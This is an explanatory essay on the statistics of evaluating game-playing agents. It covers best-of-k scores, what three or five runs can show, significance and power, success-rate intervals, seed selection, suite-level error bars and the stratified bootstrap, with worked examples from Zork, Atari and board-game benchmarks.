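Suppose an agent scores 40 in nine attempts out of ten and 70 in the tenth, purely by luck. The chance of at least one 70 in $k$ independent attempts is $1 - 0.9^k$, so the expected best score is

$$40 + 30 \times (1 - 0.9^k)$$

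| Attempts | Chance of at least one 70 | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 43.0 |
| 5 | 41% | 52.3 |
| 20 | 88% | 66.4 |
| 50 | 99% | 69.8 |

The agent's average stays at 43 throughout. A steadier agent that always scores 50 would beat it in a comparison based on one attempt but lose in one based on the best of five. Methods therefore need the same number of attempts, and the paper has to state that number.

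Kim and Hwang give every language-model agent 1,000 commands per run. ReAct, which reasons before each command but remembers nothing between episodes, uses them for 20 episodes of 50 commands. Reflexion also plays 20 episodes, so both agents have the same number of chances at a lucky high score. Their best scores in Zork I are almost the same, 48.3 for ReAct and 48.0 for Reflexion, even though only Reflexion learns from earlier episodes. GLoW has the same budget, but it can start a new 50-command exploration from a point it has already reached, so its best score can build on earlier progress. ReAct must reach its best score within 50 commands of the start of the game.

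The same table includes older methods that had different budgets and reported different kinds of score. Its figures for DRRN match those of Hausknecht and colleagues, which are averages over the last 100 episodes of training. The table therefore compares DRRN's average of 32.6 in Zork I with GLoW's best score of 73.0. DRRN's best score was at least 39.

An agent whose play varies more can have a higher maximum score than a consistent agent but a lower average. Li and colleagues compared Static and Reflexion over 50 episodes of Zork III, Deephome and ZTUU. In most cases Reflexion had the higher average and Static the higher maximum. They found the same pattern in a small maze, where Reflexion reliably collected a reward of 40 but never found one worth 80, which Static occasionally reached. The average is the right measure when every attempt counts, and the maximum is right when someone needs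 a single good solution and can discard the failures.

A narrow error bar around a best score doesn't mean that the agent plays consistently. In the example above, single attempts have a standard deviation of 9 points, but the best of 50 attempts has a standard deviation of only about 2, because nearly every set of 50 includes a score of 70.

Li and colleagues compare agents with people by Learn2Play Bench's Max measure, the average of each run's best score. Claude Opus 5.5 has a Max of 80.1, against 84.3 for the top human. But they also picked the top human by Max, which adds another round of selection and favours players who had a lucky episode. When scores are averaged over all episodes, Opus 5.5 has 61.0 and that player has 53.5.

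## What three or five runs can show on one game

Error bars in papers on text games usually rest on three or five runs. How much they can show depends on how the scores of single runs are distributed. The most favourable case is a bell curve, or *normal distribution*, where scores cluster symmetrically around the true mean and extreme ones are rare. Standard formulas give the limits of what a few runs can show in that case, but scores in text games are often distributed less favourably.

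### The limits for bell-shaped scores

Suppose researchers run a method three times and draw a bar of one standard error on either side of the mean. Such a bar contains the true mean about 68% of the time with a large number of runs, but only 58% of the time with three, because the standard error is estimated from the same three scores. If those scores happen to be close together, the bar is short even when they are far from the true mean.

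For three runs, the chance that a bar of $k$ standard errors either side contains the true mean is

$$\frac{k}{\sqrt{k^2+2}}$$

With three runs and normally distributed scores, an interval of one standard error either side of the mean covers the true mean with probability $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 58%. Two standard errors, which many readers take for a 95% interval, give 82% coverage. Reaching 95% takes 4.30 standard errors. If the estimated standard deviation is 10 points, the 95% interval extends 25 points either side of the mean with three runs, twice as far as with five.

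| Runs | Chance that ±1 standard error contains the true mean | Standard errors needed for 95% | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 4.30 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 63% | 2.78 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 66% | 2.26 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 67% | 2.09 | 0.76 to 1.5 |

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, as the last column shows. An estimated standard deviation of 10 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 5 to 63. In 22% of three-run experiments, the estimate is less than half the true value.

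Having only a few runs weakens claims about reliability most. Kim and Hwang found that the spread between runs in Zork I tripled when they removed one part of GLoW. This is weak evidence that the part makes GLoW more reliable, because two sets of three runs with the same true spread would differ in measured spread by a factor of three or more about one time in five.

### How far apart two methods have to be

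Researchers often compare two methods with a *t-test*. For $n$ runs of each method and a shared standard deviation $s$, it calculates

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{s\sqrt{2/n}}$$

and converts the result to a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the two methods had the same true mean. By convention, a difference is *significant* if the p-value is below 0.05. Two equally good methods will then look different in 5% of experiments, which is the price of being able to detect anything at all.

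The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. The usual target is 80%. To reach it, the true means have to be 3.1 standard deviations apart with three runs per method, or 2.0 with five. These are very large differences. At 3.1 standard deviations, a run of the better method would beat a run of the other more than 98% of the time.

A difference of one standard deviation is substantial, since the better method would win 76% of pairings of one run from each method. Three runs per method would detect it only 16% of the time, and five runs 29%. Reaching 80% takes 17 runs per method.

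In the game Enchanter, GLoW averaged 61.7 points against 50.0 for IGE, and Kim and Hwang list this among its strong improvements. But the runs varied so much that a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.5. If the spreads in these runs are typical, three runs of each method could reliably detect only a difference of about 57 points or more. Confirming a true difference of 11.7 points would take about 40 runs of each.

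A rough formula for the number of runs per method, at the 5% level and with 80% power, is

$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of single runs and $\Delta$ the true difference. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement, applies this formula to a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99.

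Nobody knows $\sigma$ beforehand. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, suggest estimating it from a pilot experiment. They compared two variants of the learning method DDPG on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Five runs of each gave means of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The p-value was 0.1, so the difference was not significant.

They then calculated that a test would miss a true difference of this size 51% of the time with five runs per variant and 19% of the time with ten. These figures fit a one-sided test, which checks only whether one particular variant is better. A two-sided test, which allows for either variant being better, would miss the difference about 68% of the time with five runs and 31% with ten. With ten runs per variant, the difference was significant.

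A pilot of five runs can underestimate how much scores vary. For bell-shaped scores with a true standard deviation of 1, Colas and colleagues show that an estimate 0.4 too low is quite possible. A researcher who wants to detect a difference of 0.9 would then plan seven runs per method instead of the necessary 17. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot, and more runs in the main experiment than the calculation gives. That pilot alone would be several times larger than most experiments on text games.

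### Shuffling the labels

A *permutation test* does not assume that scores follow a bell curve. If the labels "method A" and "method B" meant nothing, every way of dividing the observed scores between A and B would be equally likely. The p-value is the share of these divisions that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one.

With three runs per agent, a two-sided permutation test can't produce a significant result at the 0.05 level, whatever the scores are. Six scores can be divided between two agents, three each, in 20 ways. Even if every run of agent A beat every run of agent B, two of the 20 divisions would be that extreme, the real one and the one in which B gets all the high scores. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.10. With four runs per agent it is 2/70 = 0.029, and with five it is 2/252 = 0.008.

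GLoW's lead in Zork I is subject to this limit. GLoW averaged 73.0 points in three runs, and ICRL, the runner-up among the language-model agents, averaged 51.7. ICRL reads its past attempts and their rewards before trying again. The reported spreads are small enough to imply that all three GLoW runs beat all three ICRL runs. A t-test gives a p-value of about 0.01, but a permutation test gives 0.10.

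The t-test gives a much smaller p-value because it also uses the distance between the groups, 3.8 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap that wide would rarely arise by chance, but three scores per method are too few to check that assumption. I find the lead convincing mainly because it is large, and I would trust the p-value of 0.01 much less.

### Identical programs that look different

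A well-known warning about using few seeds comes from Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained an agent with the TRPO algorithm on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different methods, and a t-test over the whole of training gave $t = -9.09$ and $p = 0.0016$.

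That p-value is probably too low. Successive points on a learning curve depend on one another, so a whole curve contains much less independent evidence than its number of points suggests. A permutation test on the ten final scores could not give a p-value below 0.008. Ten runs can also be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some of those splits will always put most of the high scores in one group. The experiment shows that a comparison based on five seeds per group can mislead, but not how often it does.

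Colas and colleagues got a similar false positive when they compared a copy of DDPG with itself on HalfCheetah. With five seeds in each group, they found a significant difference (p = 0.031). To measure how often this happens, they took 42 runs of one program, repeatedly drew two groups from them at random, and counted how often the groups differed significantly.

With five runs per group, a t-test that allows for unequal spreads raised a false alarm slightly more than 5% of the time. A *bootstrap* interval, which re-draws scores at random from those observed, did so about 10% of the time. Five scores rarely include the extremes of the distribution, so the re-drawn samples rarely include them either. Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

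The t-test thus limited false alarms fairly well in their experiment. With five runs, low power and the habit of comparing means or learning curves by eye, without any test, are bigger problems than false alarms from a properly run test.

### When one discovery decides the score

Text-game scores often depend on whether a run makes a particular discovery, as APEX's scores did in Deephome. Scores then cluster around two or more values, with few in between.

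Take a made-up game in which a method normally scores 30, but finds a hidden passage in 30% of runs and then scores 80. Its true mean is 45. Three runs can turn out in four ways:

| Runs that find the passage | Probability | Reported mean ± standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.3% | 30.0 ± 0 |
| 1 | 44.1% | 46.7 ± 16.7 |
| 2 | 18.9% | 63.3 ± 16.7 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 80.0 ± 0 |

About a third of the time, all three runs miss the passage. The paper then reports a mean that is 15 points too low and a standard error of zero. If normal runs varied by a point or so, the standard error would be slightly above zero but just as misleading. Even a 95% t interval contains the true mean only in the two middle rows, which occur 63% of the time. With five runs, the interval contains the true mean 83% of the time. It takes nine runs to have a 95% chance of finding the passage at least once.

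Suppose two laboratories test this method with three runs each. There is a 45% chance that one reports 30 ± 0 while the other finds the passage and reports at least 46.7. If they had given the method different names, readers would probably conclude that one method was stuck and the other had solved the problem.

In Zork III, Kim and Hwang report 4.3 ± 0.9 for GLoW and 3.7 ± 0.9 for IGE. Since the ± figures are standard deviations, only one set of whole-number scores fits each result: 3, 5 and 5 for GLoW, and 3, 3 and 5 for IGE. The averages differ only because one more GLoW run scored 5 instead of 3. Two identical methods with an even chance of scoring 3 or 5 on each run would get different averages in 69% of such three-run experiments.

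Arcade games can show the same pattern. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* lists a Space Invaders score of 20.0 ± 28.3 for three different models. The paper reports ten seeds, but its averages for the game 2048 don't fit that number. Every score in 2048 is a multiple of 4, and an average of 1,830.7 over ten games would require an odd total of 18,307. Three games totalling 5,492 would give the same average. If Space Invaders also had three runs per model, each of the three models must have scored 0, 0 and 60.

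A few runs can miss rare failures as easily as rare successes. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimated score distributions from 250 runs each of DQN, a learning program, on small control tasks. Many distributions were lopsided or had two peaks. On Lunar Lander, where the program has to land a spacecraft, one setting usually worked well but had a long tail of bad runs. A researcher who ran only three seeds would most likely see the good peak and miss the instability. If a method collapses in 20% of its runs, there is a 51% chance that none of three runs will collapse.

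### Counting successes instead of averaging points

If a game has one decisive discovery, researchers can count how many runs make it. Each run then simply passes or fails. For $n$ runs with an observed success rate $\hat p$, the usual 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The error-bar formula relies on the *central limit theorem*, which states that averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. With no successes in three runs, the formula gives 0 ± 0, which would mean success is impossible.

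Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated language models with known true success rates, using tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, intervals labelled 95% contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. With three questions, their set-up implies about 50%, because in half of the simulated tests the model gets all three questions right or all three wrong, and the interval then has no width.

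They recommend two alternatives that avoid this collapse: the *Wilson interval*, a formula designed for success rates, and a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating all success rates as equally likely and updates on the results. The arithmetic is the same for game runs as for their questions, provided the passes and failures are independent. With no successes in three runs, the Wilson interval goes from 0 to 56% and the Bayesian one from about 1% to 60%, so a method that fails all three could still have a success rate above 50%. With no successes in five runs, the Wilson interval still reaches 43%.

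Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal approximation works well enough when its assumptions hold, but they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to calculate and no worse in large samples, so there is little reason to work out whether a sample is large enough. Critics of Bayesian methods object that the starting assumption influences the result. That matters a lot with three runs, though here the Wilson interval, which needs no such assumption, gives almost the same answer as the Bayesian method.

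A follow-up by Arawjo (2026), *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, extended these tests to more methods and kinds of score, in simulations with 15 to 100 items. Arawjo also recommends the Wilson interval for a single success rate. For comparing two systems on the same items, an older formula by Bonett and Price was more dependable than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in almost every setting, and Arawjo strongly advises against them below 100 items. The accompanying evalstats software prints no statistics for fewer than 15 items. That cut-off is partly a judgement call, but three or five runs fall far below it.

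### Adding runs until a result appears

These error rates hold only if the researcher fixed the number of runs in advance and reports all of them. A researcher who runs five seeds, checks the p-value, and adds five more if it isn't significant has a second chance of a false alarm. For bell-shaped scores, two checks at the 5% level raise the false-alarm rate to about 8%, and five equally spaced checks raise it to about 14%. A researcher who keeps adding runs and testing will eventually find a significant difference even between two identical methods.

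Adding runs is legitimate if the test accounts for it. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) presents a procedure for comparing trained agents in batches of runs. The researcher chooses the batch size and the maximum number of batches beforehand, then uses a permutation test after each batch to decide whether to stop. The tests share a total false-alarm rate of, say, 5%, so with six batches each test gets 0.83%. If the first batch has five runs per method, it can end the experiment only if every run of one method beats every run of the other, because only that result gives a p-value (0.008) below the 0.83% threshold.

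A researcher can also stop once the estimate is precise enough, whichever method is ahead. *CELEUS* (2026) tests language models this way, adding test results until the confidence interval is narrower than a chosen width. It uses intervals designed for repeated checking, and in experiments on real data they missed the true value less than 5% of the time. With only a few runs, an ordinary interval would be a poor guide to when to stop, because three scores can be similar by luck and make it very narrow.

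### Keeping the best seeds

Dropping bad runs distorts the results more than adding new runs does. For bell-shaped scores, reporting the best three of five runs raises the expected mean by 0.55 standard deviations, and reporting the best five of ten raises it by 0.74. The remaining scores are also closer together, so the error bar shrinks. In the game with the hidden passage, keeping the best three of five runs raises the expected mean from 45 to 54. In 16% of experiments, the reported result would be 80 ± 0, although the method finds the passage in less than a third of its runs.

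Henderson and colleagues wrote that such selection was "not uncommon" in published results. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) noted that several well-known software packages included code to search for the best seed. Researchers can also do this unintentionally. *Let's Play Again* (2019) describes choosing which seeds to report as a hidden case of multiple comparisons, because the researchers have in effect run many tests but readers see only one. The problem has carried over to language-model agents, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against picking the best run after seeing the results.

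If a method consists of training several networks, say five, and using only the best one, it is fair to report that network's score. The score has to come from new episodes, because the one that got the network chosen was partly luck.

### When a few runs are enough

The strongest defence of small experiments is that large differences take few runs to detect. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of language model, software and settings ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. At that median, they calculate that detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 runs per agent, 2 points takes nine, 5 points takes two, and 10 points takes one.

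Their general point is right. One model solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature zero, with a standard deviation of 1.0 in both cases. Detecting a difference of 11 standard deviations doesn't take ten runs. But the smallest run counts in their list are enough only if the researcher already knows the standard deviation. If the researcher has to estimate it from two runs of each agent, a t-test would detect the 5-point improvement only about 45% of the time, instead of the intended 80%. With one run each, the standard deviation can't be calculated. A researcher can use one from an earlier, larger experiment, provided both agents vary about as much as the agents in that experiment did.

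The scores also must not have rare, large jumps. Each run in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment averages 500 tasks, so one lucky solution moves the score by only 0.2 points. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the scores did not clearly depart from a bell curve in a statistical check. A run on one text game is not averaged over many tasks, and a single discovery can double its score.

The number of runs needed to tell the same two methods apart can differ greatly between tasks. Mathieu and colleagues compared two learning programs, SAC and PPO, on simulated robots. Five runs of each were enough to establish a difference on HalfCheetah, but 30 runs of each were not enough on Hopper, a one-legged robot. Of the 18 papers using such robots at a leading machine-learning conference in 2022, 11 used three to five runs.

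A large lead is also weaker evidence when there are many comparisons, because a method tested against ten equally good rivals has many chances to beat one of them by luck. Colas and colleagues recommend dividing the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. GLoW was compared with four other language-model agents in Zork I, which lowers the threshold to 1.25%. Its p-value of about 0.01 against ICRL is just below that, if the scores follow a bell curve.

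Three runs are better evidence about a method's typical score than about its mean. GLoW's three runs all beat ICRL's three, which is good evidence that GLoW usually scores higher. But if ICRL scored 50 in 70% of its runs and 150 in the other 30%, its true mean would be 80, higher than GLoW's reported 73, and there would be a 34% chance that none of its three runs reached 150. Nothing in Kim and Hwang's results suggests that ICRL can do this, but three runs can't rule it out.

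## Error bars for the average over all games

The average over 54 games with three runs each draws on 162 runs, so it can be far more precise than the score in any single game, which draws on only three. Its precision depends on the scale the researchers chose and on whether they want to know about the games they tested or about similar games that nobody has tried yet.

### From one game to the whole suite

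Statisticians call the squared standard error of a mean its *variance*. When several quantities vary independently, the variance of their sum equals the sum of their variances. Good luck in one game then partly cancels bad luck in another. A suite average is the sum of $G$ game means divided by $G$, and dividing a quantity by $G$ also divides its standard error by $G$. The standard error of the suite average is therefore

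$$\text{SE}_{\text{suite}} = \frac{1}{G}\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 + \dots + \text{SE}_G^2}$$

Normalising follows the same rule. Dividing a game's scores by its maximum $M$ divides their standard error by $M$ too, so an error of 1 point becomes 0.003 in Zork I and 0.143 in Zork III. For the lead of method B over method A, the two variances add again:

$$\text{SE}_{B-A} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

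If all games are equally noisy, averaging over $G$ of them shrinks the standard error by a factor of $\sqrt{G}$. Suppose normalised scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs in each of 54 games. Three runs per game give a standard error of 0.058 for one game, but only 0.008 for the average over all 54.

The formula fails if the games share a source of luck. For example, a lucky training run for Meta-TTL's coach could raise the scores in all games, and adding more test games would not average out that luck. Wang (2025) makes the same distinction in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*: variances add when a model answers each question with separate randomness, but not when one training seed affects all the answers. To measure luck in training, researchers have to repeat the training and compare the resulting suite averages.

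### One lead on two scales

Suppose two methods play three runs of each of three games:

| Method | Zork I | Zork III | Detective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35, 42, 49 | 2, 3, 4 | 180, 216, 252 |
| B | 42, 49, 56 | 1, 2, 3 | 252, 288, 324 |

Both methods have standard deviations of 7, 1 and 36 points in the three games. The standard error of either method's average raw score is

$$\frac{1}{3}\sqrt{\frac{7^2}{3} + \frac{1^2}{3} + \frac{36^2}{3}} \approx 7.1$$

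and the standard error of the lead is $\sqrt{2}$ times that, or 10.0. Dividing by the maximum scores of 350, 7 and 360 turns the standard deviations into 0.020, 0.143 and 0.100. The same calculation then gives 0.034 for each method and 0.048 for the lead.

| | Raw scores | Normalised scores |
|---|---|---|
| A's average | 87 | 0.383 |
| B's average | 113 | 0.409 |
| B's lead | 26 | 0.026 |
| Standard error of the lead | 10.0 | 0.048 |
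| Lead in standard errors | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Share of variance from Zork I | 4% | 1% |
| Share of variance from Zork III | 0.1% | 66% |
| Share of variance from Detective | 96% | 32% |

B looks clearly better on raw scores, but the two methods are indistinguishable once scores are normalised. B averages one point less in Zork III, which lowers its normalised score there by 0.143 and offsets most of the 0.220 it gains in the other two games. Normalising also magnifies the noise in Zork III. Even the raw lead is less certain than 2.6 standard errors suggests, because nearly all of its estimated uncertainty comes from six Detective scores. A t-test that allows for such a small sample gives a p-value just above 0.05.

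The shares of variance show where extra runs would help. Three more runs of each method on Zork III would lower the standard error of the normalised lead from 0.048 to 0.039, while three more on Zork I would leave it at 0.048. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of language models that control robots, applies this idea to 42 tasks. It uses four episodes for each of the 23 tasks whose scores varied most in earlier trials, and one for each of the other 19. These 111 episodes give a steadier overall score than the 126 needed to run every task three times. The researchers chose in advance which tasks to repeat, and repeating a task gives it no extra weight in the average.

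Averaging run 1 over all games, doing the same for runs 2 and 3, and using the spread of the three suite averages gives a less stable standard error than the formula. If the runs are independent, their numbering is arbitrary, yet it changes the result. Renumbering A's runs in the example can produce a standard error anywhere from 0.004 to 0.051, while the formula always gives 0.034. Wang simulated a test of 100 questions with five random right-or-wrong answers to each. Variance estimates based on the five whole-test averages had about 500 times the variance of estimates based on the individual questions.

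### These games, or games like them

The standard error of 0.048 describes how much B's lead would vary if researchers repeated the experiment on the same three games. Someone choosing a method for a different text adventure needs to know how much the lead would vary with other games, which means treating the three games as a sample rather than as fixed.

The spread of B's leads between games answers that. They are +0.020 in Zork I, −0.143 in Zork III and +0.200 in Detective, with a mean $\bar d$ of 0.026. If $d_g$ is the lead in game $g$, the standard error for sampled games is

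$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G(G-1)}\sum_{g=1}^{G}(d_g-\bar d)^2} \approx 0.099$$

This is twice the error for fixed games, because it includes real differences between games as well as luck within them.

An error bar that treats the games as a sample needs only one run per game, since luck in those runs already adds to the spread between games. The APEX comparison appears to have one run per game, so nobody can calculate an error bar for its nine games as a fixed set. Treating them as a sample gives Reflexion's lead of 1.8 percentage points over ACE a standard error of 3.2 points, so the lead is well within what a different choice of games could produce.

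Researchers disagree about when to treat test items as a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a sample from an infinite pool, so that the score measures an underlying skill. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes drawing a task and then an attempt at it. Wang argues that ignoring the choice of questions makes sense only if those exact questions matter, as in a driving test with published questions. Agarwal and colleagues hold the games fixed in their main results. When they also resampled the games in a 55-game Atari comparison, the intervals became much wider.

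The Jericho games are not a random sample of text adventures, and several belong to the same series. The error for sampled games is therefore probably too small for predicting scores on new games. It is still the more useful error for most readers, because they will never need an agent for these particular games.

### More games or more runs

Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true lead between games, and $\sigma$ the typical standard deviation of single runs within a game. For $G$ sampled games and $R$ runs of each method per game, the variance of the average lead is

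$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{G} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{G \cdot R}$$

More runs per game shrink only the second term, while more games shrink both. In the example, $\sigma$ is about 0.10 and $\tau$ about 0.15, though an estimate of $\tau$ from three games is very rough. With these values, the formula gives:

| Games | Runs per game | Runs per method | SE, fixed games | SE, sampled games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
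| 3 | 3 | 9 | 0.048 | 0.099 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 0.034 | 0.093 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 0.034 | 0.070 |
| 18 | 1 | 18 | 0.034 | 0.049 |

If the three games are treated as a sample, the standard error would still be 0.087 even with infinitely many runs on each. But with only one run per game, researchers cannot estimate $\sigma$, so they cannot compute the error bar that treats the games as fixed. If B's true lead were 0.026, researchers would need about 350 sampled games with three runs each to detect it with 80% power.

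Miller calculates how much repeated attempts reduce the variance of the score on pass-or-fail tasks whose difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Compared with one attempt per task, two attempts cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. With 198 such tasks and two models whose results have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks, making ten attempts per task instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

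Adding more games doesn't reduce every source of uncertainty. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied rankings of language models that work through different *scaffolds*, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. Some models work better with some scaffolds than with others, so a ranking can depend on the scaffold. Their formula divides the variation tied to tasks by the number of tasks, and the variation tied to scaffolds by the number of scaffolds. They measured reliability as the share of variance in the scores that reflects lasting differences between models, so its maximum is 1. On the benchmarks they analysed, adding infinitely many tasks of the same kind would raise reliability by at most 0.097. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise it from about 0.44 to 0.75.

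The same limit applies to the APEX comparison, which used a single language model. Playing another fifty games would make the ranking on that model more certain, but it wouldn't show whether Reflexion also beats ACE on a different model.

### Pairing and clusters

The error of 0.099 relies on *pairing*, which means subtracting A's score from B's within each game before measuring the spread. Both methods do well in Detective and badly in Zork I, and subtraction removes this shared difference between games. Without pairing, the standard error for sampled games would be 0.245. Miller calls the improvement "free" because it requires only the scores for each game, with no new data. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% correct would have to differ by 11 percentage points to reach significance without pairing, and by 8 with it. Combining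 pairing with many answers to each problem lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

Pairing individual runs requires a real link between them. The example lists each method's scores in ascending order, so subtracting A's Zork I scores from B's in that order gives 7, 7 and 7, with a standard error of zero, but only because the scores were sorted. A shared seed can link two runs, but the link may be weak. Agarwal and colleagues trained an Atari method called DER twice with the same 100 seeds and found little correlation between the two sets of scores, because graphics processors don't always repeat a calculation exactly.

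Related games cause the opposite problem, since they make a suite look more informative than it is. If a method's leads tend to be similar within a group of games, or *cluster*, the group contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. Miller's correction adds up the deviations within each cluster $c$ before squaring them:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{G}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{g \in c}(d_g-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

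Deviations in the same direction add up, and opposite ones cancel. In DROP, a reading test, 9,622 questions cover only 588 passages, and the clustered standard error of a model's score was three times the ordinary one. If EARN's lead in each of its 11 tasks were identical at all three limits, the true standard error would be $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7, times the one calculated by treating the 33 settings as independent. The correction is unreliable with only a handful of clusters, so it does not help with a suite of six or nine games.

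### The stratified bootstrap

The formulas above work for means. The interquartile mean and the median have no equally simple formula, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend a *stratified bootstrap*, which estimates the uncertainty by redrawing runs separately within each game. For one method it works as follows:

1. In each game, draw as many runs as the experiment had, at random and with replacement, so the same run can appear more than once. For A, this might give 35, 42 and 42 in Zork I, 3, 4 and 4 in Zork III, and 180, 216 and 252 in Detective.
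2. Normalise these scores and calculate the summary. Here the mean is 0.412, compared with 0.383 for the original runs.
3. Repeat both steps thousands of times. Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 repetitions.
4. Sort the results and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

Every redrawn set contains all the games, so this interval treats them as fixed. Researchers who want to treat tasks as a sample can redraw the tasks instead. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) redraws tasks within each benchmark but keeps the set of benchmarks fixed. Each task is drawn with every system's attempts at it, so the systems are still compared on the same tasks.

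Agarwal and colleagues tested how using only a few runs affects reported results on Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives agents only 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, in each of 26 games. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs. The team trained five published methods 100 times on every game, which gave 2,600 scores per method. They then repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs to see what a typical paper could have reported. Including further runs for checking, the project used 18,200 training runs and 2,400 to 3,600 days of processor time.

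The published medians of human-normalised scores turned out to be unreliable. *RLiable* (Agarwal and Castro, 2021) lists CURL, SPR and DrQ as methods whose published medians were too high, and DER as one whose median was too low. DER had appeared worse than OTR but may be better. CURL's figure was also higher because its developers reported the best of ten evaluations during training. When scored the same way, DER did far better than CURL.

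The median also shifts systematically with the number of runs. Noise changes the order of the games, so the expected median of 26 noisy averages differs from the median of the 26 true ones. SPR's expected median differed by 0.03 between five and 100 runs, more than a third of its average improvement of 0.08 over a version of DrQ. Between three and 100 runs, the median shifted by 0.05 and the interquartile mean by only 0.006. Agarwal and colleagues found that a precise median takes 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers regarded as plenty.

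The intervals were tested by treating 200 runs of DER as the truth, drawing 10,000 smaller sets of runs, and counting how many of the 95% intervals contained the true value. The stratified bootstrap's intervals were too narrow with three runs per game, but their coverage was close to 95% with between five and ten, and the method did well with ten. A bootstrap for a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and in many games its coverage was still too low with 30.

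*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) explains why more games don't fix this. With $n$ runs per game, the bootstrap's standard error for a mean is too small by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}}$$

and $n$ is the number of runs in each game, not in the whole suite. Three runs on each of 26 games make 78 scores, but the factor is still 0.82. For a mean over many games, an interval labelled 95% would then contain the true value about 89% of the time with three runs, 92% with five and 94% with ten. In the example, the bootstrap would give B's normalised lead a standard error of 0.039 instead of 0.048. Researchers can correct a mean's bootstrap error by dividing it by the same factor.

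### Why overlapping bars are not a test

Two methods can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap, though readers often treat overlap as a tie. Suppose the intervals are independent and extend $h$ either side of the averages. They overlap unless the averages are at least $2h$ apart, but the interval for the lead extends only $\sqrt{2}h$, or about $1.41h$, either side. A lead between $1.41h$ and $2h$ is therefore significant even though the bars overlap. With standard-error bars, a gap between the bars does not guarantee a significant difference. When two such bars of equal length just fail to overlap, the p-value is about 0.16 even with many runs.

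Results from a board-game tournament show this. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, ran 480 three-player matches in ten strategy games, such as Carcassonne and Splendor. Each of the 12 players was a language model combined with a scaffold. A player's score is the percentage of opponents it finished ahead of, with half credit for ties, and all ten games count equally.

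The three results of a match depend on one another, since only one player can come first. The team therefore resampled whole matches 5,000 times within each game and kept the ten games fixed. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with the OpenCode scaffold, at 75.6%, and second with Codex, at 75.4%. The interval for this 0.2-point lead runs from −8.6 to 9.3 points, so the order of the top two is unknown.

Qwen3.8-Max scored 70.2% with the Qwen Code scaffold (interval 64.5% to 75.7%) and 58.3% with OpenCode (51.9% to 64.7%). The two intervals overlap slightly, but the interval for the 11.9-point difference (3.2 to 20.5 points) excludes zero, so Qwen Code was probably the better choice on these ten games.

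It is much less clear whether Qwen Code would be better on other board games. Its advantage ranged from +41.7 points in The Castles of Burgundy to −33.3 in Ark Nova. If we treat the ten games as a sample of board games, the average advantage has a standard error of 7.2 points and a 95% interval from about −4 to 28, which includes zero.

Two methods may still differ when the interval for their difference includes zero. In the Atari 100k experiment, SPR's improvement over DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs per game but became significant with more. Agarwal and colleagues therefore prefer to report an interval for the difference rather than declare a result significant or not.

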